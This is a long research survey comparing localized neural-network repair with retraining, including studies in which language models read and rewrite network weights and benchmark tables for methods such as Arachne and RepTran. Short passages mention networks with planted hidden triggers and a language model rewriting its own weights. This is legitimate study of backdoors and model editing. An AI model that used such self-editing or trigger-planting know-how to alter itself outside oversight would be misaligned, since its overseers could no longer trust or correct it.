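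In *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026), a method called Soteria changes the attention heads judged most responsible for harmful answers. This reduced harmful answers much more than changing random heads in the same way. The thesis calls the effect of random heads marginal, but for one model and one group of languages, changing them lowered the share of harmful answers from 44% to 29%. This control suggests that the choice of heads does not explain the whole reduction. The experiment did not compare Soteria with training the whole model.

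The size of the trained part may explain some of the disagreement. On average, a random half of the heads contains half of the best ones, and a random 30% of a model's weights contains 30% of those a selection method would pick. Such large random parts usually include enough useful weights to learn the task. When Sohn and colleagues chose only about ten weights at random, Arachne's patches hardly changed the classifier. The choice of weights should therefore matter more as the patch gets smaller, though the experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

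Choosing the components more accurately might also help. Chen and colleagues first fine-tuned the whole model on arithmetic, located the circuit it used afterwards, then trained only that circuit in the original model. This gave substantially higher accuracy on both arithmetic and the science questions than selecting the circuit before any fine-tuning. But it requires a full fine-tuning run before the localized one, so it doesn't save any training. For now, the result mainly shows that the right components to change can differ from those the model uses before the repair.

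## Can a language model write a weight patch as it writes a code patch?

Language-model agents that repair code read a program, work out what is wrong and write new code. In November 2026, several research groups had language models do the same with a neural network's weights. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) named the practice in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. The language model reads the network's weights, reasons about what they compute and writes new values, without gradient training. In one demonstration, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of the weights of a small language model that often got stuck repeating itself. The small model's accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

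In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) replied that a skilled researcher could have done this too, and that the small model had one specific looping problem. That matters little for repair, since programmers can also fix the bugs that agents fix. In practice, it matters more whether these edits work better than methods that take fewer resources. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for weight editing, adds that an agent allowed to run the network without limit could find an edit by trial and error, without understanding the weights. Most of the studies below therefore limit or forbid such runs.

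### Repairing clinical networks from their printed weights

In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) trained small networks to screen requests for radiotherapy plans. Each network receives eight numbers, such as dose limits and volumes, and either passes the request to automated planning or escalates it to a physicist and a physician. A four-rule protocol defines which requests need escalation. One rule applies when the spinal cord dose limit is lower than the patient's anatomy allows.

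Nusrat and Nusrat planted flaws in 18 networks through the training data. In 12 of them, one rule had applied only together with another during training, so the network ignored it when it applied alone. Three networks had learned a spinal-cord threshold that was off by 3 gray (the unit of radiation dose), and three had a hidden trigger. Another three networks had no planted flaw.

Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, received the protocol and all 433 of the network's weights and biases as text. It had no tools and could not run the network. It had to describe which requests the network handled wrongly and list the smallest set of changes that would correct the errors. Nusrat and Nusrat then tested each edited network on about 420,000 requests. A repair succeeded if the edited network mishandled at most 5% of the requests affected by the flaw.

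The shifted threshold shows how such an edit works. Suppose a neuron receives the sum

$$z = 0.2\,d + b$$

where *d* is the number of gray by which the requested cord limit is too low. With a bias *b* of −0.52, the neuron switches on only when *d* exceeds 2.6. Changing the bias to 0 makes it switch on as soon as the limit is too low. These numbers are invented, but the real neurons switched on at 2.5 to 2.7 gray, and Claude corrected each network by changing the biases of one to three of them.

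Claude found 16 of the 18 flaws, missing only two of the triggers, and its edits removed all 16. Fine-tuning on 200,000 correctly labelled requests repaired all 18 networks:

| | Claude's edits | Fine-tuning, constant step size | Fine-tuning, decreasing step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks repaired | 16 of the 16 with a detected flaw | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Parameters changed, of 433 | 1 to 53 (median 3) | 378 to 431 | 432 or 433 |
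| Correct decisions broken | None in 14 networks, 2 and 18 in the others | 0 to 2,538 (median 32) | 0 to 114 (median 3) |
| Computing time per run | Mostly minutes to tens of minutes | 0.6 seconds | About 3 seconds |

Claude's edits broke fewer correct decisions and needed no data. But the four rules are easy to write as a program that can label any number of requests for fine-tuning. Testing all 21 networks with the same program took 0.4 seconds and exposed every flaw, including the triggers. Simple statistics of the weights also revealed the 15 flaws that weren't triggers, although Nusrat and Nusrat chose each statistic knowing which kind of flaw to look for.

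### Why gradient training failed on the same neurons

In four earlier pilot networks, Nusrat and Nusrat also tried gradient training on only the neurons that Claude had edited, but this did not repair the networks. Training learned nothing when it started from nearly inactive neurons. When it started from active ones, the best run caught 78% of the affected requests, and training changed between 128 and 1,952 of 16,000 other decisions. In the same test, Claude's edits had caught all of the affected requests without changing any other decision.

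The pilot networks did not apply a rule about the lower jaw, so they had no faulty calculation to correct. Claude wrote the missing calculation into three neurons in each network. Eleven of the twelve neurons had been active on fewer than 3% of requests. Gradient training can hardly change a neuron that is almost always off, as with dormant backdoor neurons, but a direct edit can give it new weights.

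So these neurons did not cause the error, but they were useful for repairing it because the network hardly needed them for anything else. A programmer might similarly put a missing check in a new function instead of changing an existing one. The best place for a patch depends on the repair method as well as on the fault. The result may not hold for other flaws. For the shifted threshold, Claude edited the neurons that computed it, and Nusrat and Nusrat did not try restricted training for that flaw.

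### A language model repairs a damaged copy of itself

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* tests whether a language model with 27 billion weights can repair a damaged copy of itself. The researchers overwrote eight rows of one feed-forward matrix in the copy with strong noise, and the copy failed all 64 mathematics problems in an initial test. They told the undamaged model only that some values were corrupted. It could read the copy's weights, run Python code up to 200 times, and run the copy up to 20 times to answer practice problems or record its activations, but it could not use gradients. The researchers scored the result on 200 new problems.

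The model first edited the early layers, but this did not help. It then compared the largest weight in each output matrix with the median and found one matrix whose largest weight was 1,397 times the median. The ratio was no higher than about 162 in any other matrix. The model capped the weights in this matrix and 19 others at 15 times each matrix's median, which changed 0.013% of the weights in the 20 matrices. Accuracy rose from 0% to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model.

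The edit made the noise smaller without restoring any of the original values. The noise had a typical size of about 2.2 and the cap was 0.108, so nearly every weight in the damaged rows must have ended up at plus or minus 0.108, about ten times the normal spread of weights in the matrix. This was enough because even noise of twenty times the normal spread had proved harmless.

Capping only the corrupted matrix would have raised accuracy to 55.0%, but the patch also changed 19 other matrices, which lowered accuracy by 22 points. All 19 were in the first eleven layers, which the model had initially identified as the likely location of the fault. GenProg removes unnecessary edits from its patches, and a similar step could have helped here.

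Models of the same family with 2, 4 and 9 billion weights left their damaged copies at 0%. The researchers conclude that the ability emerges with scale, but they ran only one repair session for each size. Repairing this kind of damage may not require a language model. In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) planted similar noise in image models, and a short script recovered 94% to 100% of the lost performance by setting unusually large rows to zero. They have not tested the script on the 27-billion-weight model.

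### Finding a fault without fixing it

*Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (Crayton, 2026) scored diagnosis and repair separately. The networks have 1,218 weights and play a repeated game in which both players choose between two actions in each round. Crayton changed one network's action in one situation and gave a mid-sized open language model the weights, the payoffs and a description of the possible opponents. The language model had no tools and received no feedback.

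A correct diagnosis had to give the shortest sequence of opponent moves after which the network plays wrongly. A successful repair had to bring the network to the best possible average payoff, which Crayton could calculate exactly. Of 18 replies, five diagnosed the fault, four repaired it and two did both, so three found the fault but failed to fix it. The counts also imply that two replies repaired a network without a correct diagnosis, although Crayton writes that no reply repaired a network it had misdiagnosed.

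The language model could read the weights well, recovering a network's whole strategy in 62 of 66 replies in a separate task, but it had difficulty writing the patch. The planted fault had moved one neuron's support from the right action to the wrong one, so undoing it required setting one weight to zero and giving another a large positive value. The median reply changed only one weight. All four successful repairs also changed only one, and reached a different but equally good strategy.

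The prompt had described the fault as a change in "one output", which may have suggested changing a single weight. With a clearer description, the median patch changed two weights, but only two of 18 replies succeeded. Claude may have done better on the clinical networks because it is a stronger language model or because the task was easier. The clinical protocol stated the correct decision for every request, whereas the game-playing task required working out the best strategy first.

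### Direct repair compared with low-rank fine-tuning

In *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space*, Bolla, Upadhayula and colleagues (2026) let the language model choose only the settings of a weight edit. They damaged five small language models by adding a pattern to 64 columns in each of two feed-forward matrices. The damaged models had to complete sentences with the right adjective. The editing model saw answers to eight prompts and summaries of the weights and activations. It chose the layers, the number of columns, the strength of the edit and a method for estimating the damaged direction. A server made up to five edits per session and returned the accuracy on 32 other prompts after each one.

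For a column *w* and an estimated direction *u* of length 1, the edit is

$$w' = w - \alpha\,(u \cdot w)\,u$$

where α is the strength. Bolla and colleagues give the example of a column (1, 2) to which the damage adds (3, 0), making it (4, 2). With *u* = (1, 0) and α = 1, the edit gives (0, 2). It removes the damage, but also the 1 that belonged there.

The comparison method was LoRA, or low-rank fine-tuning, which freezes the existing weights and trains a small addition to them. It was trained for 25 steps with 32 labelled examples. The table shows accuracy on held-out completions and perplexity on ordinary sentences for the three models that generate text from left to right. The damage had reduced their accuracy to about 2% or less.

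| | Original | Direct repair | LoRA | Direct repair, then LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, accuracy | 75.0% | 74.5% | 87.0% | 95.3% |
| SmolLM2, perplexity | 66.4 | 66.3 | 184.3 | 68.0 |
| Qwen2.5, accuracy | 76.6% | 76.6% | 89.6% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5, perplexity | 21.0 | 20.9 | 47.1 | 22.0 |
| Pythia, accuracy | 70.3% | 65.6% | 0% | 71.4% |
| Pythia, perplexity | 194 | 202 | 137 million | 343 |

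Direct repair restored most of the original accuracy and hardly changed perplexity. LoRA did better on the task in two of the three models because it also learned the task from the labelled examples. However, it left the damage in place and made the models worse at predicting other text. Its loss had no term for preserving ordinary text, and adding one might have reduced this decline. Repairing first and training afterwards gave the highest accuracy in all three models.

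The language model contributed little to most of these repairs. A script that always made the same kind of edit reached 74.5% on SmolLM2 and 66.1% on Pythia. Feedback helped in one session on Qwen2.5. The first edit gave 6 correct answers out of 64, so the language model switched to another method of finding the direction and got 49 correct. An automatic search with the same number of trials matched the language model on Qwen2.5 but failed on Pythia.

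### What does a written diagnosis add?

A patch found by search, such as Arachne's, lists new weight values without explaining them, whereas a written diagnosis makes claims that people can test before they apply the patch. Nusrat and Nusrat tested 49 descriptions of requests that a network supposedly handled wrongly. They confirmed 37 and found eight partly right and four false. A description also gives a reviewer specific inputs to check, as do the generated tests that helped people review code patches.

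Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 could usually repair a faulty image model if it diagnosed the fault correctly. The faults were ones that can arise when someone moves a model to another system, such as colour channels in the wrong order. Claude could read the weights and run the model up to 50 times, and in most rounds it was not told whether there was a fault. It repaired the model in 115 of the 124 cases where its diagnosis was correct and in none of the 13 where the diagnosis was wrong. A correct diagnosis often makes the correction obvious. For example, if the colour channels are known to be in the wrong order, they only need reordering.

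Overall, Claude repaired 123 of 162 faulty models and left all 21 fault-free ones unchanged. Li and colleagues then wrote a repair script, knowing the kinds of fault. On 48 models, the script repaired 30 and Claude repaired 33. On 15 models with new kinds of fault, the script repaired four and Claude repaired all of them. A language model is therefore most useful when the kinds of fault aren't known in advance.

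An existing explanation can also help the language model. In *Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics* (2026), agents that received an explanation were faster to repair a flaw in a network that analyses sprays of particles.

But a plausible diagnosis does not guarantee a good patch. The 27-billion-weight model named the right matrix and still changed 19 others. Nusrat and Nusrat also did not test Claude's claims about what the neurons it named did by switching those neurons off.

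### Where the edits did harm

Claude sometimes damaged clinical networks after a wrong diagnosis. When it had not finished after 45 minutes, Nusrat and Nusrat asked for an immediate answer. In one such answer, Claude reported a flaw in a healthy network, and its two-parameter edit made 2,018 correct decisions wrong. In another, it changed a single parameter in a network with a hidden trigger. The edit left the trigger in place and made the network miss 1,181 requests that it had previously escalated. Testing the edits before use would have exposed both problems.

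Other edits worked in the main test but failed when the network ran with 16-bit numbers, which computers often use to save time. The usual 16-bit format cannot represent values above about 65,500, and some of Claude's repairs contained weights as large as 20 million. Every edit with weights of 100,000 or more failed in this format. In nearly all of these cases the network's score became undefined, so the network sent every request to automated planning, including those that a physician should have seen.

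### Flaws that nobody planted

Most of these experiments used planted flaws, so the researchers knew that a suitable edit existed. Claude did less well with an accidental flaw. All four pilot networks wrongly passed about a quarter of the requests whose only problem was a missing anatomical structure, and Claude overlooked this flaw every time.

Damage from training may also be harder to repair by editing weights. Bolla and colleagues damaged four language models by training them on unrelated data, with steps that were too large or with wrong labels. Scripted edits changed average accuracy by at most 0.6 points, while LoRA raised it to between 72% and 77%. They report no comparable average for edits chosen by a language model, but such edits would have to use the same kinds of operation.

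The clearest successes in repairing flaws that nobody planted involve answers that never finish. The looping model that GPT-6 Astra repaired is one example. The 27-billion-weight model also edited its own undamaged weights, and its best edit raised accuracy on 490 new problems by 6.6 points. That edit added 0.5 to one kind of bias in every layer of a certain type, after which fewer answers ran out of space. The model withdrew its edit in five of its first eight sessions under this procedure. According to Li and colleagues, Takehi and colleagues found that editing could remove an obstacle but could not add an ability the model lacked.

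Confusions such as shirts labelled as T-shirts are a different kind of error. Li and colleagues describe a benchmark by Ropinski and Kranz in which agents correct confusions in image classifiers on request. The agents almost always edited the final layer, and accuracy then fell by three to four points.

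## Do localized repairs correct more unseen errors than retraining?

Retraining corrected more unseen errors than localized repair in the broadest direct comparison available. You et al. tested 16 repair methods on image classifiers, using images that none of the methods had used for the repair. Methods that adjust the whole network corrected 14.82% of the errors on average, about twice as many as methods that change selected neurons or layers, but also caused slightly more regressions.

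### Sixteen methods on the same data

You and colleagues group the methods by how much of the network each one treats as faulty. Six are model-level methods, which train or adjust all the weights:

- Apricot moves the weights towards those of copies that classify an input correctly.
- Editable Training uses a loss that should make later corrections less disruptive.
- FSGMix and DeepRepair alter the training pictures to resemble the failures, then fine-tune the network on them.
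- HUDD groups failures with similar internal activity, finds similar pictures in the repair set and retrains on those.
- HybridRepair adds labels to new pictures of kinds that are rare in the training data.

The other ten methods are localized. REASSURE and 3M-DNN work at the layer level, and 3M-DNN looks for the smallest change to one section of the network. The eight neuron-level methods, including Arachne, CARE, NeuRecover and I-REPAIR, choose particular neurons or weights to change.

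The five networks ranged from a small digit classifier to one with 249 layers:

| Dataset | Content | Accuracy before repair | Test pictures | Errors among them (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 97.90% | 5,000 | 105 |
| UTKFace | Faces, two categories | 90.33% | 1,976 | 191 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, ten categories | 86.22% | 5,000 | 689 |
| CIFAR10S | CIFAR-10 with some pictures in grey | 65.54% | 10,000 | 3,446 |
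| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 categories | 71.70% | 25,000 | 7,075 |

You et al. used separate images for repair, validation and testing. They checked that they could reproduce each method's published results, then ran it three times on each dataset.

| | Errors corrected | Relative change in accuracy | Test pictures newly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-level | 14.82% | +0.17% | 1.94% |
| Neuron-level | 7.32% | −1.01% | 1.72% |
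| Layer-level | 5.99% | −0.50% | 0.94% |

A plain average of the individual repair rates in the study gives somewhat different figures, about 19.5%, 7.2% and 4.9%, but the same order.

The last column is the negative flip rate, a share of all test pictures, while the repair rate is a share of the errors, despite the printed formula. Together they give the change in accuracy in percentage points:

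$$\text{change in accuracy} = \text{error share} \times \text{repair rate} - \text{negative flip rate}$$

On CIFAR10S, Apricot had a repair rate of 2.62% and a negative flip rate of 1.33%. The network was originally wrong on 34.46% of the pictures, so accuracy should fall by 1.33 − 0.3446 × 2.62, or 0.43 percentage points. It did, from 65.54% to 65.11%.

Few repairs were clearly worthwhile. A method corrected more than 5% of the errors without lowering accuracy in only 11 of 63 cases. These were ten of the 25 model-level cases and one of the 38 localized ones.

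### The methods that failed

Sixteen methods on five datasets would give 80 cases, but 17 are missing. Twelve of these are localized repairs that could not run. REASSURE needs at least three fully connected layers in a row, which three of the networks lacked. VERE, which uses verification to choose its changes, could run only on CIFAR-10. 3M-DNN ran out of memory on ImageNet. NeuRecover needs earlier versions of the network from training, which were unavailable for ImageNet and too similar to each other on CIFAR10S.

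The other five, all model-level, ran but lowered accuracy by more than 10%: Editable Training on three datasets, and Apricot and HybridRepair on ImageNet. The averages in the table leave these cases out, which makes model-level repair look safer than it was. If every missing case is counted as a failure, ten of 30 model-level attempts corrected more than 5% of errors without losing accuracy, compared with one of 50 localized attempts. Retraining still does better, but anyone using it needs a validation set to catch occasional large losses of accuracy.

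Three model-level methods (FSGMix, DeepRepair and HUDD) and five neuron-level ones, including Arachne and I-REPAIR, worked on all five datasets.

### Does the advantage come from changing the whole network?

You et al. think retraining corrects more unseen errors than localized repair. They argue that training all the weights keeps the neurons working together and lets the network learn from the data as a whole. Changing individual neurons may disrupt this coordination and overfit the repair to local features. They attribute the low repair rates of layer-level methods to constraint solving and verification, which avoid large changes to the weights.

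These explanations are plausible, but the study did not test them. A test would require training a whole network and a chosen part of it on the same pictures with the same procedure. The 16 methods differ in both pictures and procedure. For example, HUDD trains on extra pictures from the repair set, while Arachne searches for new weight values and, according to You and colleagues, needs only the training data. The study also did not include ordinary further training on the repair set, without specially selecting or altering pictures. Some of the model-level advantage may therefore come from better data.

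Another explanation fits the results at least as well. Methods may correct more errors when they change the network's behaviour more, wherever they make the change. Statistical tests by You and colleagues sorted the methods into groups with similar repair rates. Apricot, Editable Training and HUDD were in the top group. The second group contained HybridRepair and two neuron-level methods, I-REPAIR and INNER. INNER trains neurons to respond to misclassified pictures as they do to correctly classified ones. FSGMix and DeepRepair, which train the whole network more gently, were in the third group with Arachne, CARE and NeuRecover.

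Methods that corrected more errors also introduced more new ones. I-REPAIR corrected 19.6% of the errors on CIFAR-10, nearly three times as many as NeuRecover, but on average 4.05% of all test pictures went from correctly to incorrectly classified after its repairs. Arachne and DeepRepair both averaged 0.48%, even though DeepRepair trains every weight, so changing few weights was not the only way to limit regressions.

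Editable Training had the most extreme result. On CIFAR10S it corrected 36.49% of the errors, roughly 1,260 pictures, but the repaired network misclassified about 1,240 others, almost one in five of those it had previously classified correctly. Accuracy therefore hardly changed. By contrast, GenMuNN, which makes small random changes to suspicious weights, caused almost no regressions but corrected no errors on four of the five datasets.

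### Larger networks

Arachne corrected 5.4% of the errors on CIFAR-10, 4.3% on CIFAR10S and 0.34% (about 24 of 7,075) on ImageNet. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by 0.02 percentage points, so the patch must have caused about 29 new errors.

FSGMix had a much larger effect on ImageNet. After FSGMix, the model misclassified nearly 880 test pictures (3.51%) that it had previously classified correctly, but its accuracy did not fall. FSGMix must therefore have corrected at least as many errors, over 12% of the original total.

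You et al. conclude that current methods suit small networks better. Apricot's results fit this pattern, as its repair rate falls from over 70% on MNIST to 2.62% on CIFAR10S, and it severely reduces accuracy on ImageNet. But the datasets differ in more than network size. ImageNet has 1,000 categories while MNIST has ten, and a network that misclassifies only 105 digits has far fewer kinds of error to correct. HUDD's largest accuracy gain, about 5%, was on CIFAR10S, which has the second-largest network. Network size is probably part of the problem for methods that search over a handful of weights, but the study cannot show how large a part.

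### Robustness and fairness after repair

A repaired network may be more accurate but still easier to fool. You et al. tested this with adversarial examples, pictures with tiny changes chosen to cause a wrong answer. On MNIST, these fooled the original network roughly 80% of the time. Repair with Apricot reduced this to 23%, and Editable Training reduced it to 16%. However, Apricot made the face classifier somewhat easier to fool.

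Repairing locally did not protect a network's robustness either. Arachne was among the three worst methods on three datasets, while I-REPAIR was among the three best on three. HUDD, the model-level method with the best record on accuracy, reportedly made networks less robust throughout. You et al. suspect that HUDD and Arachne both overfit to a small number of failing images, but they did not test this by varying the number of images.

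The fairness tests compared the networks' errors between people of different races in UTKFace and between coloured and grey pictures in CIFAR10S. The measure is the average gap between two groups in their true and false positive rates, so zero is best. INNER did best, narrowing the gap by 34% on UTKFace and 8% on CIFAR10S. 3M-DNN did worst, widening it by 44% in one case.

The percentages for faces make a small change look large, because the original gap was only about 0.020 and INNER reduced it to 0.013. On CIFAR10S, the gap fell from about 0.319 to 0.293. Two model-level methods, Apricot and HUDD, also narrowed the gap on faces, by 31% and 24%. These results give little sign that localized repair is generally fairer or less fair than retraining. None of these repairs was designed to improve fairness, unlike the experiment in which Arachne was used to correct misclassified pictures of women.

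Because no method did best on every measure, You et al. also tried combining the repaired network's answers with those of the original, for instance by averaging the probabilities that the two networks assign to each category. On the face classifier repaired with Apricot, this reduced regressions, the fairness gap and the vulnerability to small changes, while accuracy stayed fairly high. It requires running two networks for every picture. They also found that Apricot and HybridRepair correct largely different errors, so combining those two repairs might help as well.

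### Is localized repair at least faster?

Speed is one of the usual arguments for localized repair, but it depends on the method:

| Method | What it changes | Time on CIFAR-10 | Time on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3M-DNN | One section of the network | 49 seconds | Ran out of memory |
| INNER | Selected neurons | 13 minutes | 2 hours |
| FSGMix | Whole network | 13 minutes | 26 hours |
| Arachne | Selected weights | 19 minutes | 8 hours |
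| I-REPAIR | Selected weights | 36 minutes | 145 hours |
| HUDD | Whole network | 7 hours | 12 hours |
| Apricot | Whole network | 227 hours | Accuracy fell by over 10% |

Layer-level methods were the fastest where they worked. Among the rest, speed depended more on the particular method than on whether it used retraining or localized repair. On CIFAR-10, FSGMix was faster than Arachne, while HUDD took more than 20 times as long as Arachne. On ImageNet, HUDD took only about 50% longer than Arachne and corrected far more errors. Apricot is slow because it trains 20 additional networks to guide its changes.

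### Why Arachne's own results look so much better

Sohn and colleagues reported that Arachne removed 61.3% of targeted errors on unseen pictures, while Apricot removed 10.2%. In the larger study, Apricot ranked in the top group for repair rate and Arachne in the third group. Most of this conflict disappears when the two studies are compared on the same question.

Sohn and colleagues usually used Arachne to correct one kind of misclassification at a time. Its repair for cats labelled as dogs removed 74 of these errors, or 71%, from the held-out half of the test pictures. But the network made about 1,375 errors of all kinds on that half, so those 74 were only 5.4% of the total. A repair that removes most errors of one kind can therefore score poorly in a study that counts every error.

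Their experiment with a random tenth of all test errors is closer to the later study. In it, Arachne's patches corrected 7.4% of the network's errors on CIFAR-10, 6.9% on traffic signs and 4.2% on clothing. Although these figures include the errors used for the repair, and the networks were smaller, they are close to the 5.4% and 4.3% that You and colleagues found on their two versions of CIFAR-10. The two studies agree fairly well about how Arachne performs on errors in general.

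The repair data may also have differed. Sohn and colleagues drew Arachne's negative inputs from half of the test pictures, whereas You and colleagues list Arachne among the methods that use training data. A network that has nearly memorized its training pictures makes few errors on them, and those few may not resemble its errors on new pictures.

Apricot's results changed even more between the studies, and computing time probably explains much of this. Sohn and colleagues stopped its training early, so its repairs took at most about nine and a half hours, whereas You and colleagues let it run for 227 hours on their CIFAR-10 network. The accuracy and regressions they report imply that it corrected about 37% of the errors there. A comparison therefore depends heavily on how much time each method gets.

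Which method does better can also depend on how success is defined. In the 2019 preprint, Sohn and colleagues counted a repair as successful if it corrected at least one negative input and broke none of the 200 positive ones in the repair set. For the second most common confusion on CIFAR-10, further training corrected 75% of the negative inputs it was given and Arachne 44%. Yet Arachne succeeded in 80% of runs and further training in only 20%, because further training usually broke at least one positive input. On these figures, Arachne is the better choice if avoiding any known regression matters more than correcting as many of the known errors as possible.

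Papers on model-level repair have also used test data carelessly. In criticizing earlier work for repairing with test pictures or using them to choose a result, You and colleagues give as examples the original papers on two model-level methods, FSGMix and DeepRepair. According to an interview study they cite, companies do not use repair methods because of inconsistent experiments of this kind and fear of damage to properties such as robustness and fairness.

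An average over all errors also does not show whether a localized method is better than retraining at correcting one particular defect, which is why Nakagawa and colleagues turned to localized repair. A fair test would aim both methods at the same defect, with the same pictures and computing time, but the comparison of 16 methods did not do this.

### Comparisons in language models

Experiments with language models compare localized repair and retraining under more equal conditions, though most teach or replace information instead of correcting naturally occurring errors. *CircuitKIT* and the other studies described earlier found that training part of a model often worked about as well as training all of it.

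*Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) reports a clearer trade-off. The researchers added and trained small components, called adapters, in a language model with 8 billion weights, either in all of its layers or only in the early, middle or late ones. They measured how well the training carried over to new cases (transfer) and how well its effects stayed within the intended limits (boundedness).

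With one learning objective, adapters in all layers scored 44.3 points higher on transfer than adapters in the early layers, but 28.3 points lower on boundedness. With another, adapters in all layers scored 18.9 points higher on transfer than adapters in the late layers, but 23.8 points lower on boundedness.

Adapters in every layer have more trainable weights in total, which could explain the better transfer. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with roughly equal totals, by enlarging the local adapters or shrinking the others, and the main differences largely remained. This is the best evidence outside image classification that spreading a change across a network helps the change generalize, and it agrees with the overall result for image classifiers. However, the model was learning new behaviour, and the researchers compared broad regions of it instead of looking for the part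 responsible for an error. Training in procedural reasoning was also an exception, as it transferred best with adapters only in the middle layers.

By contrast, *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) reports that fine-tuning all the weights of a language model scored lower than fine-tuning a random selection of them on five of six measures. On one measure, the scores were 15.66 for all the weights and 43.77 for the random selection. Because the selection was random, this advantage must come from restricting the training rather than from choosing the right weights. The random selection had the same size and structure as one made by the paper's own method, which chooses weights by estimating what they will be after fine-tuning. The paper reports that this method works better than selecting from the current weights, which fits Chen and colleagues' earlier finding that the useful components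 can change during training.

*IRepair* (2025) also lets the choice of which parts to train change during training. It borrows from program slicing, which extracts the parts of a program that can affect a particular result. IRepair looks for the blocks of a language model that contribute most to its errors and concentrates the training on them. The reasoning is that updating the whole model can harm general performance more than the corrected errors justify.

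As with Apricot, a badly configured baseline can reverse the result. Researchers who edit facts in language models long considered fine-tuning weaker than specialized methods such as ROME. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) traces fine-tuning's poor results to flaws in how earlier studies implemented it. With these flaws corrected and training limited to a well-chosen part of the model, fine-tuning beat the leading editing methods, and it still worked with 100,000 edits and on models with up to 72 billion weights. This result supports localized repair by ordinary gradient training, but the study compared it with other editing methods, so it does not show that training part of a model works better than retraining all of it.

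The choice of test for side effects matters just as much. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025) tested edited language models on general-knowledge questions and found that most editing methods left performance much as before. It also compared the models' answers before and after editing on questions written specifically for the edits. On these questions, methods that had looked equally harmless on the general test differed clearly.

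## Does a localized repair remove errors or move them elsewhere?

If a repaired network recognizes more cats, it may have become better at telling cats from dogs, or it may just answer "cat" more often. When Arachne repaired a network that confused the two, the gain in recognizing cats came with a similar loss in recognizing dogs. RepTran uses the same kind of search on a larger network, and its published results are detailed enough to count the errors each repair corrects and creates.

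### How RepTran chooses weights

RepTran repairs a vision transformer with 12 blocks of layers, but it changes weights only in the last block's feed-forward module. This module turns 768 activations into 3,072 and then back into 768, using about 4.7 million weights. Ishimoto and colleagues give each of the 3,072 neurons in the middle a score:

$$\text{neuron score}(i) = \text{VDiff}(i)\times\text{MisAct}(i)$$

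$$\text{VDiff}(i)=\Big|\sum_j\big|\Sigma^{\text{cor}}_{ij}\big|-\sum_j\big|\Sigma^{\text{mis}}_{ij}\big|\Big|$$

MisAct is the neuron's average activation on the targeted errors. In the formula for VDiff, $\Sigma_{ij}$ is the covariance of neurons *i* and *j*, which measures how much their activations rise and fall together. RepTran calculates this covariance once over correctly classified pictures and once over the targeted errors, so VDiff is large if the neuron varies much more in one group than in the other. RepTran scales MisAct and VDiff to between 0 and 1 and then multiplies them, so a neuron with values of 0.9 and 0.1 scores only 0.09, while one with 0.6 on both scores 0.36.

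RepTran then multiplies each weight's gradient loss and forward impact, the two measures from Arachne, by the score of the neuron the weight connects to. It averages the two results and selects the highest-ranked weights. In the main experiment, it selected 472 weights, or 0.01% of those in the module, and used differential evolution to search for new values.

Ishimoto and colleagues tested RepTran on 18 problems from two collections of photographs, CIFAR-100 (100 categories) and Tiny-ImageNet (200 categories). On average, it corrected 74.7% of the targeted errors in held-out pictures and broke 1.5% of the correct answers. Arachne corrected 17.1% and broke 0.2%. RepTran's results depended on the kind of error:

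| Targeted error | Average repair rate | Average break rate |
|---|---|---|
| One category mistaken for another | 88% | 0.8% |
| A category that the network often missed | 89% | 2.6% |
| A category that the network often chose wrongly | 48% | 1.2% |

When a network fails to recognize pictures of one category, a patch can correct them by making the network predict that category more often, but the network then also predicts it for pictures of other things. That would explain why these repairs broke the most correct answers. Pictures wrongly assigned to one category belong to many others, so no single shift in the network's predictions corrects them all.

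### From percentages to pictures

Each repair targeted only a few errors, while thousands of correct answers could break. The counts below are approximate because the published break rates have only one decimal place:

| | Targeted errors corrected | Correct answers broken |
|---|---|---|
| First CIFAR-100 problem, RepTran | 20 of 21 | 82 of 9,118 |
| First CIFAR-100 problem, Arachne | 4 of 21 | 18 of 9,118 |
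| Problem with the highest break rate, RepTran | 12 of 13 | 492 of 8,634 |
| Same problem, Arachne | 2 of 13 | 35 of 8,634 |
| Average of all 18, RepTran | 15 of 20 | 134 |
| Average of all 18, Arachne | 3 of 20 | 13 |

Ishimoto and colleagues consider the trade-off reasonable, since the break rate never exceeds 5.7% and the repair rate reaches 95.2%. But the 5.7% amounts to almost 500 pictures that the network got right before the repair and wrong after it, whereas the 95.2% amounts to only 20 corrected pictures.

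These counts still don't give the net change in accuracy, because a patch can also correct errors that it did not target:

$$\text{net change} = \text{targets corrected} + \text{other errors corrected} - \text{correct answers broken}$$

In the first CIFAR-100 problem, the network made 861 other errors on the test pictures. If the patch corrected 62 of them, the network would be as accurate as before. Neither the repair rate nor the break rate includes these 861 pictures.

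Leaving the other errors aside, 20 corrections outweigh 82 new errors if a targeted error does more than about four times as much harm as a new one. The repair may also be worthwhile if the targeted error is more common in use than in the test set. In either case, someone has to examine the new errors.

RepTran may break so many correct answers partly because it averages the scores of errors and correct pictures separately. In the first problem, the repair set had 19 targeted errors and probably about 9,100 correct pictures. If the search used all of them, then even with α at 1, correcting one error could count as much as keeping about 480 correct answers. Ishimoto and colleagues varied α from 1 to 10 and found no significant effect on either rate, perhaps because correct answers carried so little weight at every setting.

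### Does the choice of weights matter?

RepTran changed 472 weights in these experiments, and Arachne changed only 11 on average. To separate the number of weights from the way of choosing them, Ishimoto and colleagues also ranked weights by Arachne's two measures and took as many as they gave RepTran. They compared the results by the harmonic mean of the repair rate and the share of correct answers kept. The figures for CIFAR-100 were:

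| Weights changed | RepTran's ranking | Arachne's measures | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.494 | 0.263 | 0.017 |
| 236 | 0.910 | 0.853 | 0.097 |
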